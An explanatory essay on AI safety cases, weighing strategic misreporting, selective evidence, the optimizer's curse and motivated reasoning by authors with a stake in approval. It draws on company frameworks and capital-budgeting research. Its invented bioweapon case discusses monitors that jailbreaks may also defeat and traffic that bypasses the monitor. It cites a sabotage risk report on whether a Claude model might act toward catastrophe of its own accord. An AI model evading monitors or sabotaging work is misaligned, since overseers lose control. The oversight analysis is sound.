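# Safety cases written by teams whose projects depend on the case being accepted

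## What is a safety case at an AI company, and what depends on its acceptance?

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why people should accept a system as safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in nuclear power, rail, defence and other hazardous industries have written them for decades. Companies that build the most capable AI models have recently begun writing them to justify releasing a model to the public or using it internally. The author usually works for the company that wants to go ahead. This raises the long-standing problem of how much to trust an argument for approval when its author stands to gain from the approval.

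The people who build and run a system are deliberately given the job of writing its safety case. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, 2025). Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The reasoning was that a regulator can set the goal, but the people who build and run the system know best how to reach it, and fixed rules go out of date in a fast-changing industry. The people with this knowledge usually also have a lot to gain from the case.

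### The parts of a case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is the level of safety the author has to show. In the paper's illustration, this is a chance below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event that kills a thousand or more people. The argument is a hierarchy of claims that together imply the objective. The evidence consists of the test results, expert opinions and records that support the claims. The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds, such as the model, safeguards and users it covers. Readers start by assuming that the system is unsafe. To overturn that assumption, the author must explain why the tests the system passed are enough, as well as list them.

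The small safety case below is for an invented model, M, and its figures are also invented. Its sub-claims follow the "robustness" and "usage monitoring" claims in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which offers them as ways to argue that malicious users cannot use a model to do severe harm.

```
TOP CLAIM: Releasing M to the public does not significantly raise
the chance that someone builds a biological weapon.
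|
|-- SUB-CLAIM 1: M refuses to help, and resists attempts to trick it.
|     Evidence: in tests, 1 attack in 100 drew a harmful answer.
|
|-- SUB-CLAIM 2: If M does help, a monitor blocks the answer.
      Evidence: in tests, the monitor missed 1 harmful answer in 100.
      DEFEATER: some of M's traffic never passes through the monitor.
```

If the two safeguards fail independently, an attack gets past both once in 10,000 tries. Independence is an unstated assumption, and it is shaky because wording that gets past the model may get past the monitor too. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would break a step of the argument. Both test results can stand even if the defeater in the tree is true, because the testers measured the monitor on traffic that it reads. If a twentieth of M's traffic bypasses the monitor, the overall rate is 0.95 × 1/10,000 + 0.05 × 1/100, or about 6 in 10,000,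 six times the claimed rate.

Gaps like this do occur. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon filters had been off for contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Real cases are also far bigger than the tree. The Anthropic report with this disclosure is 186 pages long and covers three threats, according to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic* (2026).

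Safety engineers traditionally develop a safety case alongside the system, from early design to decommissioning. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that work on AI safety cases concentrates on deployment, when the developer argues that tests of the finished model turned up nothing bad. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that test flights are one step among many. The timing also matters for bias, because an author who starts when the training money is spent and the launch is close can still change the safeguards and the wording, but hardly the model.

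### Who writes, reviews and approves

Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and OpenAI (ChatGPT) have all published rules for safety cases, but they use different terms. Google DeepMind calls them "safety cases" and Anthropic calls them "Risk Reports", while OpenAI has a Capabilities Report, a Safeguards Report and a written justification for accepting the remaining risk. All of these are safety cases in substance, since each supports a decision that the company may go ahead.

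Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff review it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually consults trusted outsiders too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with deployment and development plans. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that can elect directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards.

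At OpenAI, staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report. If a model needs protections, they also write a Safeguards Report describing those protections and the remaining risk. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews both reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision, and may do so without the group. The same leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms, which it can renew. The board can reverse the decision. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, the company also documents why the risks are acceptable and under which foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold, which comes close to listing defeaters.

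Google DeepMind discloses the least about who writes and approves its safety cases. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a safety case once a model reaches a "critical capability level", meaning that it could contribute to severe harm without added safeguards. An "appropriate governance function" must then find the remaining risk acceptable. The company doesn't name that function or the people who write the case. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, so the forum is probably the approver of safety cases, or one of them.

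The best example with named authors and reviewers is still a pilot report that Anthropic published in October 2025. Samuel Bowman, Misha Wagner, Fabien Roger and Holden Karnofsky wrote it. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed it internally for the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed it externally. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk that Claude Opus 4 would, of its own accord, take actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. They finished the main draft on 20 August and edited it after the reviews came in, and both reviewing teams could read the passages redacted from the public version, according to Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025). Both teams endorsed the level of risk but doubted parts of the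 argument, and the report was published with some disagreements unresolved.

They also explained that they avoided "safety case" in the title because it might suggest they were arguing that the risk was below a threshold fixed in advance, when they meant to describe the risk as they saw it. This probably helps with candour, since authors who don't have to meet a threshold have less reason to understate the risk. But somebody still reads the description and decides whether to carry on.

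The pilot is a weak test of how pressure affects authors. Anthropic had already deployed Opus 4, and its policy did not yet require such a case, so a worse conclusion would have embarrassed the company without delaying the model's launch. The stakes have risen since. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy changes that it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, because it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached the capability threshold at which its policy required a full case. It published the report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and made regular Risk Reports part of the policy two weeks later. Internal review has continued under the new policy, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists a draft internal review among the evidence METR received.

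### What acceptance releases

The three companies attach different permissions to an accepted case.

| | Further training | Internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leadership rules on development plans when it approves a Risk Report | A risk analysis is due within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly more risk than earlier ones | No Risk Report for each launch, but a separate published analysis for a significantly more capable model |
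| Google DeepMind | Needs no safety case | Needs one only for high-risk uses of a model that could speed up or automate AI research | Needs one once the model reaches a critical capability level |
| OpenAI | Needs adequate safeguards if the model reaches "Critical" capability | Rules cover significant agents that advance the capability frontier | Needs adequate safeguards if the model reaches "High" capability |

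At Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the launch of a finished model can therefore depend on a safety case. At OpenAI, a case can also matter earlier, during development. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, then an unreleased model. OpenAI's rules require safeguards at that level even while a model is being developed.

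Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, each covering all its public models together. Writing one seldom delays a particular launch, and the analysis of internal use can come after that use has begun. The stakes are less tied to any single launch than at the other two companies, but they may be higher, because a finding that the risks were unacceptable would call into question every model Anthropic sells.

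### What each group has at stake

At AI companies, the people who want a model launched are often not the people who write its safety case, so the description "teams whose projects depend on the case" fits only in part. The engineers who trained the model have spent months on it, and their professional standing, perhaps their next promotion, depends on its release. Safety staff more often write the case. Anthropic, for example, published its pilot on the blog of its alignment researchers, who work on keeping models' goals and behaviour in line with what people intend.

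Safety researchers have a professional reason to be cautious, because they would lose more respect among other safety researchers by signing a case that later fails than by delaying a product. But several other pressures discourage caution.

Money is one thing that depends on a safety case being accepted. AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, so safety researchers as well as engineers gain financially from a successful launch. Anthropic does not allow outside reviewers to hold a financial stake in the company, a condition that most of the staff who write its safety cases presumably could not meet. Shares would also fall after a disaster, which gives staff who own them some reason to be careful. But that reason is limited, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, while a catastrophe would mainly harm people who own none.

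Safety staff feel the pressure of a launch date differently from engineers. They write the safety case late in the process, so any earlier delay leaves them less time, and an author who concludes that the model isn't ready to launch yet is visibly the one holding it up. That author also relies on the training team for access and data, and will need their goodwill for the next model.

Pride in their own work can also give authors a stake in the case. Much of a typical case concerns safeguards, and safety staff build many of those. At Google DeepMind, staff develop the safeguards and assess the remaining risk in a single process of improving, testing and revising the protections. An author may therefore be assessing a filter that they or a close colleague designed. This stake would remain even if the company paid everyone a flat salary and had no launch date.

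Internal reviewers work for the same company as the team that writes the safety case and also own shares in it, but their job is to find fault, and they earn credit for doing so. Members of OpenAI's advisory group also have to consider whether they will be reappointed. Leaders have the largest stakes both for and against accepting a case, because they own the most shares and set the launch date, but would also take the blame for a disaster.

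On balance, the person writing an AI safety case seems less partisan than a manager pitching a pet project. The training team's enthusiasm can still influence the case indirectly, because that team supplies much of the information the writer relies on.

### Persuading leadership and persuading outsiders

Two audiences have to accept a safety case. Its authors persuade the company's leadership, and the company then persuades outsiders, including regulators, customers and the public.

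Leaders have strong reasons to want the truth from their staff. They cannot fix a weakness they have not heard about, and they suffer the damage from a bad launch. Some of the internal rules make sense only if leaders want the truth. For example, Anthropic shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, many of whom could spot a weak argument.

Once leaders have approved a safety case, they have to defend that decision to outsiders, so they share whatever stake the team that wrote it had in the case being accepted. Some of those outsiders have legal powers. OpenAI designed its governance framework to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

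One document often has to serve both the company's leaders and the public. Anthropic's chief executive signs the same Risk Report that the public reads, apart from redactions. A writer who knows the public will read the report may hesitate to tell the chief executive in it that a key piece of evidence is weak.

When a competitor is about to release a similar model, a chief executive may also want permission to launch more than an accurate estimate of the risk, and staff will notice. Anthropic has a rule for a similar situation. The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if the decision to proceed rests heavily on the argument that other companies' systems pose much of the risk anyway. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks also allow them to consider competitors' models when judging how much risk a release adds, but have no equivalent requirement.

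### Capital budgeting

Companies faced a version of this problem long before AI, in deciding how to spend their own money. In a large firm, each division's manager proposes investments, such as a new factory or product line. Headquarters can't fund every proposal, so the divisions compete for money. Economists call this competition an internal capital market, and the process of choosing among the proposals is called capital budgeting.

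The standard yardstick is net present value, or NPV. Money that arrives later is worth less than money today, since the firm could have earned a return on it in the meantime, so each future sum is scaled down before the cost comes off:

```
NPV = -C0 + C1/(1+r) + C2/(1+r)^2 + ... + CT/(1+r)^T
```

C0 is the outlay now, C1 to CT are the cash the project brings in each year up to year T, and r is the yearly rate of return that the firm requires. A positive NPV means that the project earns more than that rate. Take a project that costs $10 million and returns $6 million in each of two years:

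| $ million | Cash | Value today at 10% | Value today at 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | −10.00 | −10.00 | −10.00 |
| Year 1 | +6.00 | +5.45 | +5.26 |
| Year 2 | +6.00 | +4.96 | +4.62 |
| NPV | | +0.41 | −0.12 |

Suppose the firm's true cost of capital, the return its lenders and shareholders expect, is 10%. At that rate the project is worth doing. Many firms require a higher minimum return, called the hurdle rate. If the hurdle rate is 14%, a hurdle premium of four percentage points, headquarters rejects the project. But the $6 million figures come from the manager, who knows the business better than headquarters does and gains pay and standing from running a bigger division. If the manager exaggerates by 2% and writes $6.12 million, the NPV at 14% becomes +$0.08 million and the project passes.

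A team writing a safety case is in roughly the position of a manager asking headquarters to fund a factory, with the company's leadership in the role of headquarters. The claimed risk corresponds to the manager's cash forecast, and the highest acceptable risk corresponds to the cost of capital. Requiring a safety margin, a gap between the claimed risk and the acceptable risk, is like adding a hurdle premium to the return a factory must earn. The comparison best fits the team's dealings with leadership; a company defending its case to outsiders is more like one selling shares to investors. An important difference is that headquarters can see within a few years whether the factory made money. But if leadership accepts a claimed one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe when the true chance is one in 100, then 99 times out of 100 nothing happens, and nobody learns that the claim was wrong.

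## What biases should be expected, even from sincere authors?

Outcomes rarely expose a wrong safety claim, so an approver has to estimate beforehand how biased a case is likely to be. A case can be too favourable even if the author doesn't lie. The author may report only the best test results or sincerely interpret the evidence too generously, and approvers tend to accept cases whose errors happened to be favourable.

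### Strategic misreporting

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of slanted advice. In the model, a well-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects both. Economists call the message cheap talk when sending it doesn't itself affect the sender's payoff and the receiver can't check it.

Suppose the safety of an AI system is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The author knows the number, and the approver knows only what the author writes. The approver wants to rate the system's safety at its true value, while the author wants the approver to rate it 0.1 higher. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the approver's rating and the rating that person wanted.

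Authors whose projects depend on acceptance can't credibly report exact figures. If the approver believed every figure, an author whose true figure was 0.5 would write 0.6. An approver who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the author would write 0.7, and so on.

Rough categories can survive. Suppose the author writes "low" for systems below some cut-off x and "high" for systems above it. An approver who reads "low" judges the system to be in the middle of the range from 0 to x, at x/2. An approver who reads "high" judges it to be at (1 + x)/2. An author whose system is exactly at x must find the two words equally attractive, or authors near the cut-off would switch words. That author wants a judgement of x + 0.1, which must therefore lie halfway between the two:

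```
x + 0.1 = 1/2 * [ x/2 + (1 + x)/2 ]
x + 0.1 = 1/4 + x/2
x       = 0.3
```

The approver then judges "low" systems to be at 0.15 and "high" ones at 0.65. The author at the cut-off wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both.

A third category would not fit. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT economics course, derives the general rule that each category must be wider than the one below it by four times the author's bias. The bias here is 0.1, so the difference is 0.4. Three categories would have widths of w, w + 0.4 and w + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 even if w is zero. A third category is possible only if the bias is below 1/12, or about 0.083.

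Most of what the author knows about good systems never reaches the approver. The author describes a system at 0.35 and one at 0.95 both as "high", so the approver can't tell them apart. The approver's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 0.18. It would be 0.29 if the author wrote nothing and zero if the approver could trust the author.

The vagueness hurts the author too. The approver allows for the bias, so the author's systems get no extra credit on average. In the model, the author's loss is about four times what it would be if the author could commit to telling the truth. Reducing the author's stake helps both sides. With a bias of 0.01, the author can credibly distinguish seven categories, and the approver's typical error falls to 0.06.

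These results assume that the author also wants the judgement to be roughly right. Wolitzky points out that if the author wants approval whatever the truth, the approver learns nothing from the message. Most people who write AI safety cases probably care to some extent whether approval is justified, since they don't want a catastrophe either.

Even an author who only wants approval may answer some questions honestly. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants a sale and doesn't care which good sells, so it has no reason to lie about which is better. This advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an author who wants a model launched might say truthfully which of two safeguards is weaker. Wolitzky doubts that the result is robust, because a slight preference between the goods could decide what the seller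 says. An author who built one of the two safeguards might well have such a preference.

Strategic misreporting in a safety case might show up as ratings in words where the author could have given figures, and as important steps supported only by the author's assurance. Neither proves bad faith. Anthropic's pilot sabotage report described the risk as "very low" without giving a number, and an honest author would do the same if the evidence didn't support a number.

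Real safety cases aren't pure cheap talk, because colleagues can check some of the claims and an author caught lying may lose their job. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie.

### Selective evidence

An author who reports only true numbers can still choose which ones to include. Suppose a team runs ten tests of a property whose true value is 0, and each result has a normally distributed random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average of all ten results will be close to 0, but the best of the ten will be about 1.54 on average. The best result falls below 0 only if all ten do, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening.

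To derive the 1.54, write Φ(x) for the chance that a single error is below x and φ(x) for the height of the bell curve at x. The best of n results is below x only if all n of them are, which has a chance of Φ(x)^n. The average of the best result follows from this:

```
E[best of n] = integral of  x * n * φ(x) * Φ(x)^(n-1)  over all x
```

| Tests run | Average of the best result, when the truth is 0 |
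|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The first few unreported tests add the most bias. Going from one test to three adds 0.85, while going from 30 to 100 adds less than 0.5.

Suppose a monitor really misses 5% of harmful answers, and a team measures the miss rate on ten sets of test questions, each with a standard error of one percentage point. The best set will show a miss rate of about 3.5%. If the safety case reports only that set, the figure is genuine, and anyone who reruns the calculation will get the same answer.

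Ten tests of one model usually share some of their error, for instance because the team ran them all in the same artificial setting. If half the variance of the error is shared, the best of ten results overstates the truth by an average of 1.09 standard deviations, instead of 1.54 if the errors were independent. But the shared error remains even if the author reports every test.

Authors can select evidence without meaning to mislead anyone. A team may have a fair reason to drop a result, such as a test that crashed halfway, used an older version of the monitor, or contained badly worded questions. But if the team looks for such reasons only after a bad result, the remaining evidence is biased in much the same way as if someone had deliberately picked the best results.

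An approver who knows how many tests were run can assume the worst about any that are missing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of suspicion in 1981. Authors with the best results will disclose them. Anyone who stays silent then looks worse, so authors with the next-best results disclose theirs too, and so on until nearly everyone has disclosed. This only works if the approver knows what evidence exists. A team can often run another test of an AI model at little expense and without telling anyone, so an approver may not know whether the case reports the only test or one of ten.

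A reader may notice that a test from the company's previous report is missing, or that the author used different sets of questions for different threats without explaining why. A complete list of abandoned tests would be reassuring, but its absence is weak evidence of selective reporting, because few authors think to write one.

### The selection effect

Even if every author is honest, reports everything, and is too harsh as often as too lenient, the accepted cases will be worse than they look.

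Suppose the true quality of safety cases follows a standard normal distribution, and each case's score is its true quality plus an independent, standard normal error. If the approver accepts every case that scores above 1, about 24% pass. The accepted cases have an average score of 1.83 but an average true quality of only 0.92, and about 55% of them have a true quality below 1.

```
score = quality + error               (standard deviation of score: √2)

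E[score | score > 1]   = √2 * φ(1/√2) / (1 - Φ(1/√2)) = 1.83
E[quality | score > 1] = 1.83 / 2                     = 0.92
```

A high score comes partly from quality and partly from errors that happen to favor the case. Quality and error vary equally in this example, so on average each accounts for half of the amount by which a high score exceeds the mean. This happens even when nobody has done anything wrong. The errors balance out over all the cases submitted, but they are mostly too generous in the accepted cases and too harsh in the rejected ones, which the approver never looks at again.

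The effect is called the optimizer's curse, after *The Optimizer's Curse*, a 2006 paper on choosing the best of several options. In the paper's corrected figures (Smith and Winkler, 2007), someone chooses between three options using an error-prone estimate of each. If all three are worth the same, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. This is the "best of three" figure from the table above, though here nobody has hidden anything. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected shortfall is 0.54. The original paper put it at 0.22 because of a simulation error, so the effect shrinks more slowly than first reported as the true values move apart.

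The correction is to pull each score back towards the average of all cases, which statisticians call shrinkage:

```
expected quality = m + w * (score - m)

w = (variance of true quality) / (variance of true quality + variance of error)
```

Here m is the average quality of all submitted cases. In the example, m is 0 and w is 1/2, so a case that scores 1.83 has an expected quality of 0.92, and a case that only just passes has an expected quality of 0.5. The weight w depends heavily on how good the tests are. It rises to 0.8 when the standard deviation of the error is half that of true quality, and falls to 0.2 when the standard deviation of the error is twice that of true quality, in which case most of a good score is luck.

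Hierarchical Bayesian analysis is one way to find these inputs. It estimates the averages and variances from the whole set of cases at once. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, recalls that an article of his, published a year after Smith and Winkler's, also used it. Online companies face the same overestimation when they run many experiments on their products and keep the changes that tested best. Mudd and four co-authors (2025) report that the overestimate grows with the noise and the height of the threshold, and is smaller when the true effect is large. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, also correct for it by shrinkage.

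AI companies would find the formula harder to use because they have written few safety cases and can't observe the true quality of any of them. They could at least estimate the error by having two teams assess the same safeguard separately and comparing the results. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) discusses another remedy, which is to get a second, independent estimate. If a new team retested the accepted cases in the example, with errors independent of the first team's, the new scores would average 0.92, and the company wouldn't need to know m or w.

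At a company that writes a handful of safety cases and accepts nearly all of them, selection may happen before the approver sees a case. An approver who accepts everything adds no selection, so the scores are right on average if there was none earlier. But teams test a safeguard, adjust it and test it again until it passes. Suppose a safeguard has a true quality of 0, the bar is 1, and none of the adjustments helps. Each test has a 16% chance of a pass through luck alone. Over five rounds with independent errors, the chance of at least one pass is 58%. The approver then sees one case, with one good score. Adjustments often do help, but the approver can't tell from the final score how much of the improvement is real.

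Selection also makes other biases worse. Suppose half the authors in the first example are honest and the other half add 1 to every score. The approver can't tell them apart and accepts any case that scores above 1. The inflators' cases pass 50% of the time and the honest authors' cases 24%, so two-thirds of accepted cases come from inflators. The inflators' accepted cases have an average true quality of 0.56, compared with 0.92 for the honest authors'.

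The selection effect can't be detected from a single safety case, because its high score may be deserved. The warning signs are that the case passed narrowly on noisy evidence and that it leaves out earlier versions that failed. Over many cases, the effect would appear as systems repeatedly proving less safe than their cases claimed. The authors can then be blamed unfairly. The abstract of a talk for INFORMS, a society for operations researchers, notes that executives whose new products keep falling short may blame the evaluators for optimism, even when the evaluations were unbiased.

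### Motivated reasoning

Authors may also believe their own overstatements. Suppose an author starts at even odds that a safeguard is good enough, then sees ten test results. Five should double the odds and five should halve them, so the odds should end up even. But the author looks harder at the unwelcome results, finds something to criticise in each, and gives them half their proper weight. The odds become 2^5 / 2^2.5, or 5.7 to 1. Without inventing or omitting any results, the author has become 85% confident in the safeguard when the results justify only 50%.

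Some of the best-known experiments on such biases used a lawsuit. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes one that Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues published in 1995. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages about a motorcyclist suing a driver for $100,000. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each predicted what a real judge had awarded, with a bonus for coming within $5,000, and then the pair tried to settle. Some participants learned their role before reading the pages and others afterwards.

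Pairs who knew their roles while reading settled less often. In this series of experiments, the motorcyclists' predictions of the award were almost twice the drivers' on average, although both sides read the same pages and had a reason to be accurate. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory (*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*). Settlements again fell when people knew their roles before reading, but by substantially less. They regard the replication as a success, although their Bayesian analysis favoured no effect. The original result probably overstates how much early knowledge of a role affects settlement.

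In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) used the same lawsuit to test a remedy on 98 business students. Before negotiating, half of the students read a warning that people often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and had to list the weaknesses in theirs. The motorcyclists' predictions exceeded the drivers' by an average of $21,783 without this step and $4,676 with it, and the share of pairs who settled rose from 65% to 96%. The smaller gap has a standard error of about $6,000, so some bias may well have remained. In the researchers' earlier work, simply telling people about the bias had no effect. People expected their opponents to be biased but thought themselves immune.

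Reminding people to be neutral doesn't seem to remove the bias that comes from their role. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, analysed a classroom exercise that randomly assigned 391 law students to represent the government, represent the defendant or sit as a judge in a mock Supreme Court case. Afterwards, over 50% of the government's advocates predicted that the government would win, against less than 20% of the defendant's advocates, with the judges in between. Most of the students had been in their roles for 40 minutes or less. In two semesters, half the students read a message before predicting that asked for their opinion as a neutral observer, and their predictions were just as biased.

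Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning" because the bias persists after people leave the role and have nothing to gain from it. If arguing one side is enough to create the bias, a company could pay its safety staff a flat salary and still get slanted safety cases.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment in which people advised either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. The advisers first made a public report to their client. They then gave the experimenter a private valuation, and earned a bonus if it was close to that of a panel of experts. The sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million, while the experts valued it at $14 million. Asked how much their role had influenced them, the sellers' advisers guessed that it had added $0.9 million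 and the buyers' advisers that it had taken off $0.1 million. Together, those guesses account for about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap between the two groups.

Some advisers received a fixed fee, others a share of the client's gains, and others the prospect of more business from the client. How they were paid made no significant difference to their private valuations. With 56 advisers and a few dollars at stake, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money, but it does show that bias can arise without a financial reason. In a further experiment, every adviser received a fixed fee and the gap was still $5.2 million. These advisers were also too sure of themselves, as 57% bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' and 25% were right.

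Students and paid volunteers may be easier to sway than professionals. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman also tested 139 auditors from one of the four biggest accounting firms, who read five difficult accounting problems. Half were told that the company had hired them, and the rest that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. The difference is modest, and the difference in a related measure, the auditors' own valuations, was not statistically significant. But the cases and the client were hypothetical, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". Auditors with a real client to keep might well favor that client more.

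*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls the long-run version of this "moral seduction". It argues that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

None of these people was writing a safety case. A closer match is *How Management Accountants Purposefully Create Cash Flow Forecasts in Capital Budgeting* (Wouters and Stadtherr, 2024), a field study of a car company. One of the two researchers worked for about three years in a department of some 200 management accountants, whose forecasts the company used to choose between investments in new car designs. Like safety staff at an AI company, the accountants didn't own the projects but depended on good relations with the managers who ran them. In the two episodes that the study describes in detail, the accountants had a preferred investment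 and chose assumptions, some numerical and some qualitative, that made the forecast support it.

The accountants knew which result they wanted, so their behaviour was partly deliberate, but they may have thought it acceptable because they believed the investment was good for the company. Strategic misreporting and motivated reasoning are hard to separate in practice, and an author may not know which of them explains a given choice. Two episodes at one company can't show how common this is (the next section takes up that question for company proposals in general), but they show how little a reader would notice. Suppose a risk estimate is the product of five factors, and the author sets each one a fifth too low. Each choice looks defensible by itself, but the estimate is only about a third of the correct figure (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

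In a safety case, bias can be seen in judgement calls that consistently lean one way. An unbiased author would err towards optimism in some assumptions and pessimism in others, whereas a motivated author tends to resolve doubts in the case's favour, rerun the tests that went badly but trust the ones that went well, and list defeaters that are easy to answer. The invented case for model M assumes that the model and its monitor fail independently, a convenient premise that a sincere author could easily leave unexamined.

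### Matching the remedy to the bias

Punishing authors who lie should deter some strategic misreporting, but it does nothing about the selection effect, which arises even when every author is honest. It also does little about motivated reasoning, because an author who believes a claim sees no reason to fear a rule against lying. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in 2002 that penalties were not the solution to biased audits, according to a summary by Management And Accounting Web. They also warned that requiring auditors to disclose conflicts of interest could make them more biased.

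Shrinkage, by contrast, corrects for honest error but not for deliberate inflation, because an author who knows that the approver will halve every score can double it first. Approvers seldom know which bias is present, so the remedies below work best together.

| Mechanism | Possible trace in a safety case | Remedy it calls for | Does punishing lies help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic misreporting | Vague grades where figures were possible; key steps that rest on the author's word | Evidence the approver can check; a smaller stake for the author | Yes, if someone can detect the lie |
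| Selective evidence | Missing or changed tests; no list of abandoned ones | A list of planned tests, fixed in advance, and a report of every test run | Only if the rules treat omission as a lie |
| Selection effect | None in a single case; a narrow pass on noisy evidence is a warning sign | Shrinkage; a fresh test after acceptance | No |
| Motivated reasoning | Judgement calls that all lean one way; only easy defeaters | A written list of the case's weaknesses; a second judgement from someone who has never argued for the project | Little |

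## How biased are the investment proposals that managers send to headquarters?

Investment proposals are a good place to look for advocacy bias, because a company can eventually compare the forecast for a factory with what it earned. The forecasts are too optimistic more often than not. The overestimates seem modest for familiar kinds of project and large for new ones, although much of the evidence is old or consists of opinions.

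The fullest account of how headquarters sees the problem comes from chief financial officers, who usually judge the proposals. In *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes (2025) describe a survey they sent to 992 firms in 11 Western European countries in April 2010. Every firm had several lines of business and sales of at least €10 million. The chief financial officers of 115 firms (11.6%) completed it. Firms from German-speaking countries made up 31% of those approached but 55% of those that replied, and large firms were more likely to reply than small ones.

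### What finance chiefs think of the forecasts

Headquarters at the median firm receives 20 proposals a year, and nearly all the finance chiefs surveyed said these come with cash forecasts or NPV calculations. According to the survey's *Internet Appendix for "The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms"* (2022), 50.9% of them thought the forecasts were higher than actual outcomes, 12.0% thought they were lower, and the rest thought they were about right. With 108 answers, the 50.9% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, before allowing for any difference between firms that replied and firms that didn't.

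Divisional managers have the knowledge and the motives to exaggerate. Some 71% of finance chiefs agreed that these managers know more about their businesses than headquarters does, and the share was 80% in firms whose divisions were in unrelated industries. Asked about motives, 55.7% agreed that divisional managers try to influence how headquarters allocates capital, and the same share agreed that managers would rather run a large division than a small one. Of the finance chiefs who saw this preference, 68% also reported lobbying, against 40% of the others. Few finance chiefs complained of laziness, and only 11% thought that their divisional managers would work harder if they ran independent companies.

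Headquarters approves 78% of the proposals it receives, on average, and looks closely at 69%. Another 39% of capital spending doesn't need its explicit approval. Hoang and colleagues suggest that managers may submit only their most promising ideas, to protect their reputation for finding good ones, so the high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that headquarters approves proposals too readily.

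Finance chiefs also consider more than the forecast when they allocate capital. About 70% rated NPV as very or highly important, while 79% gave that rating to the manager's ability to deliver the expected results and 83% gave it to top management's own strategic information. A manager's track record may therefore matter at least as much as the manager's figures.

### The remedies that headquarters uses

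The survey asked how important each of nine practices was for getting truthful forecasts. Finance chiefs whose firms used a practice for some other reason were supposed to tick "not important". The table shows the share who rated each practice very or highly important. It also groups firms by how severe their finance chiefs considered conflicts of interest with divisional managers, based on five questions about matters such as lobbying and a preference for large divisions.

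| Practice | All firms | Milder conflicts | More severe conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie divisional managers' pay to the whole firm's performance | 72.5% | 62.1% | 83.7% |
| Require information that headquarters can check | 68.8% | 63.8% | 76.7% |
| Set the hurdle rate above the true cost of capital | 53.2% | 62.1% | 44.2% |
| Carry out post-audits | 44.0% | 41.4% | 46.5% |
| Guarantee each division a minimum budget | 33.0% | 27.6% | 37.2% |
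| Give more weight to industry information from outside the firm | 23.9% | 22.4% | 25.6% |
| Penalise distant cash flows more than NPV does | 22.0% | 24.1% | 18.6% |
| Make more of a manager's pay depend on performance if the manager claims better prospects | 17.4% | 13.8% | 23.3% |
| Rotate managers between divisions | 12.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |

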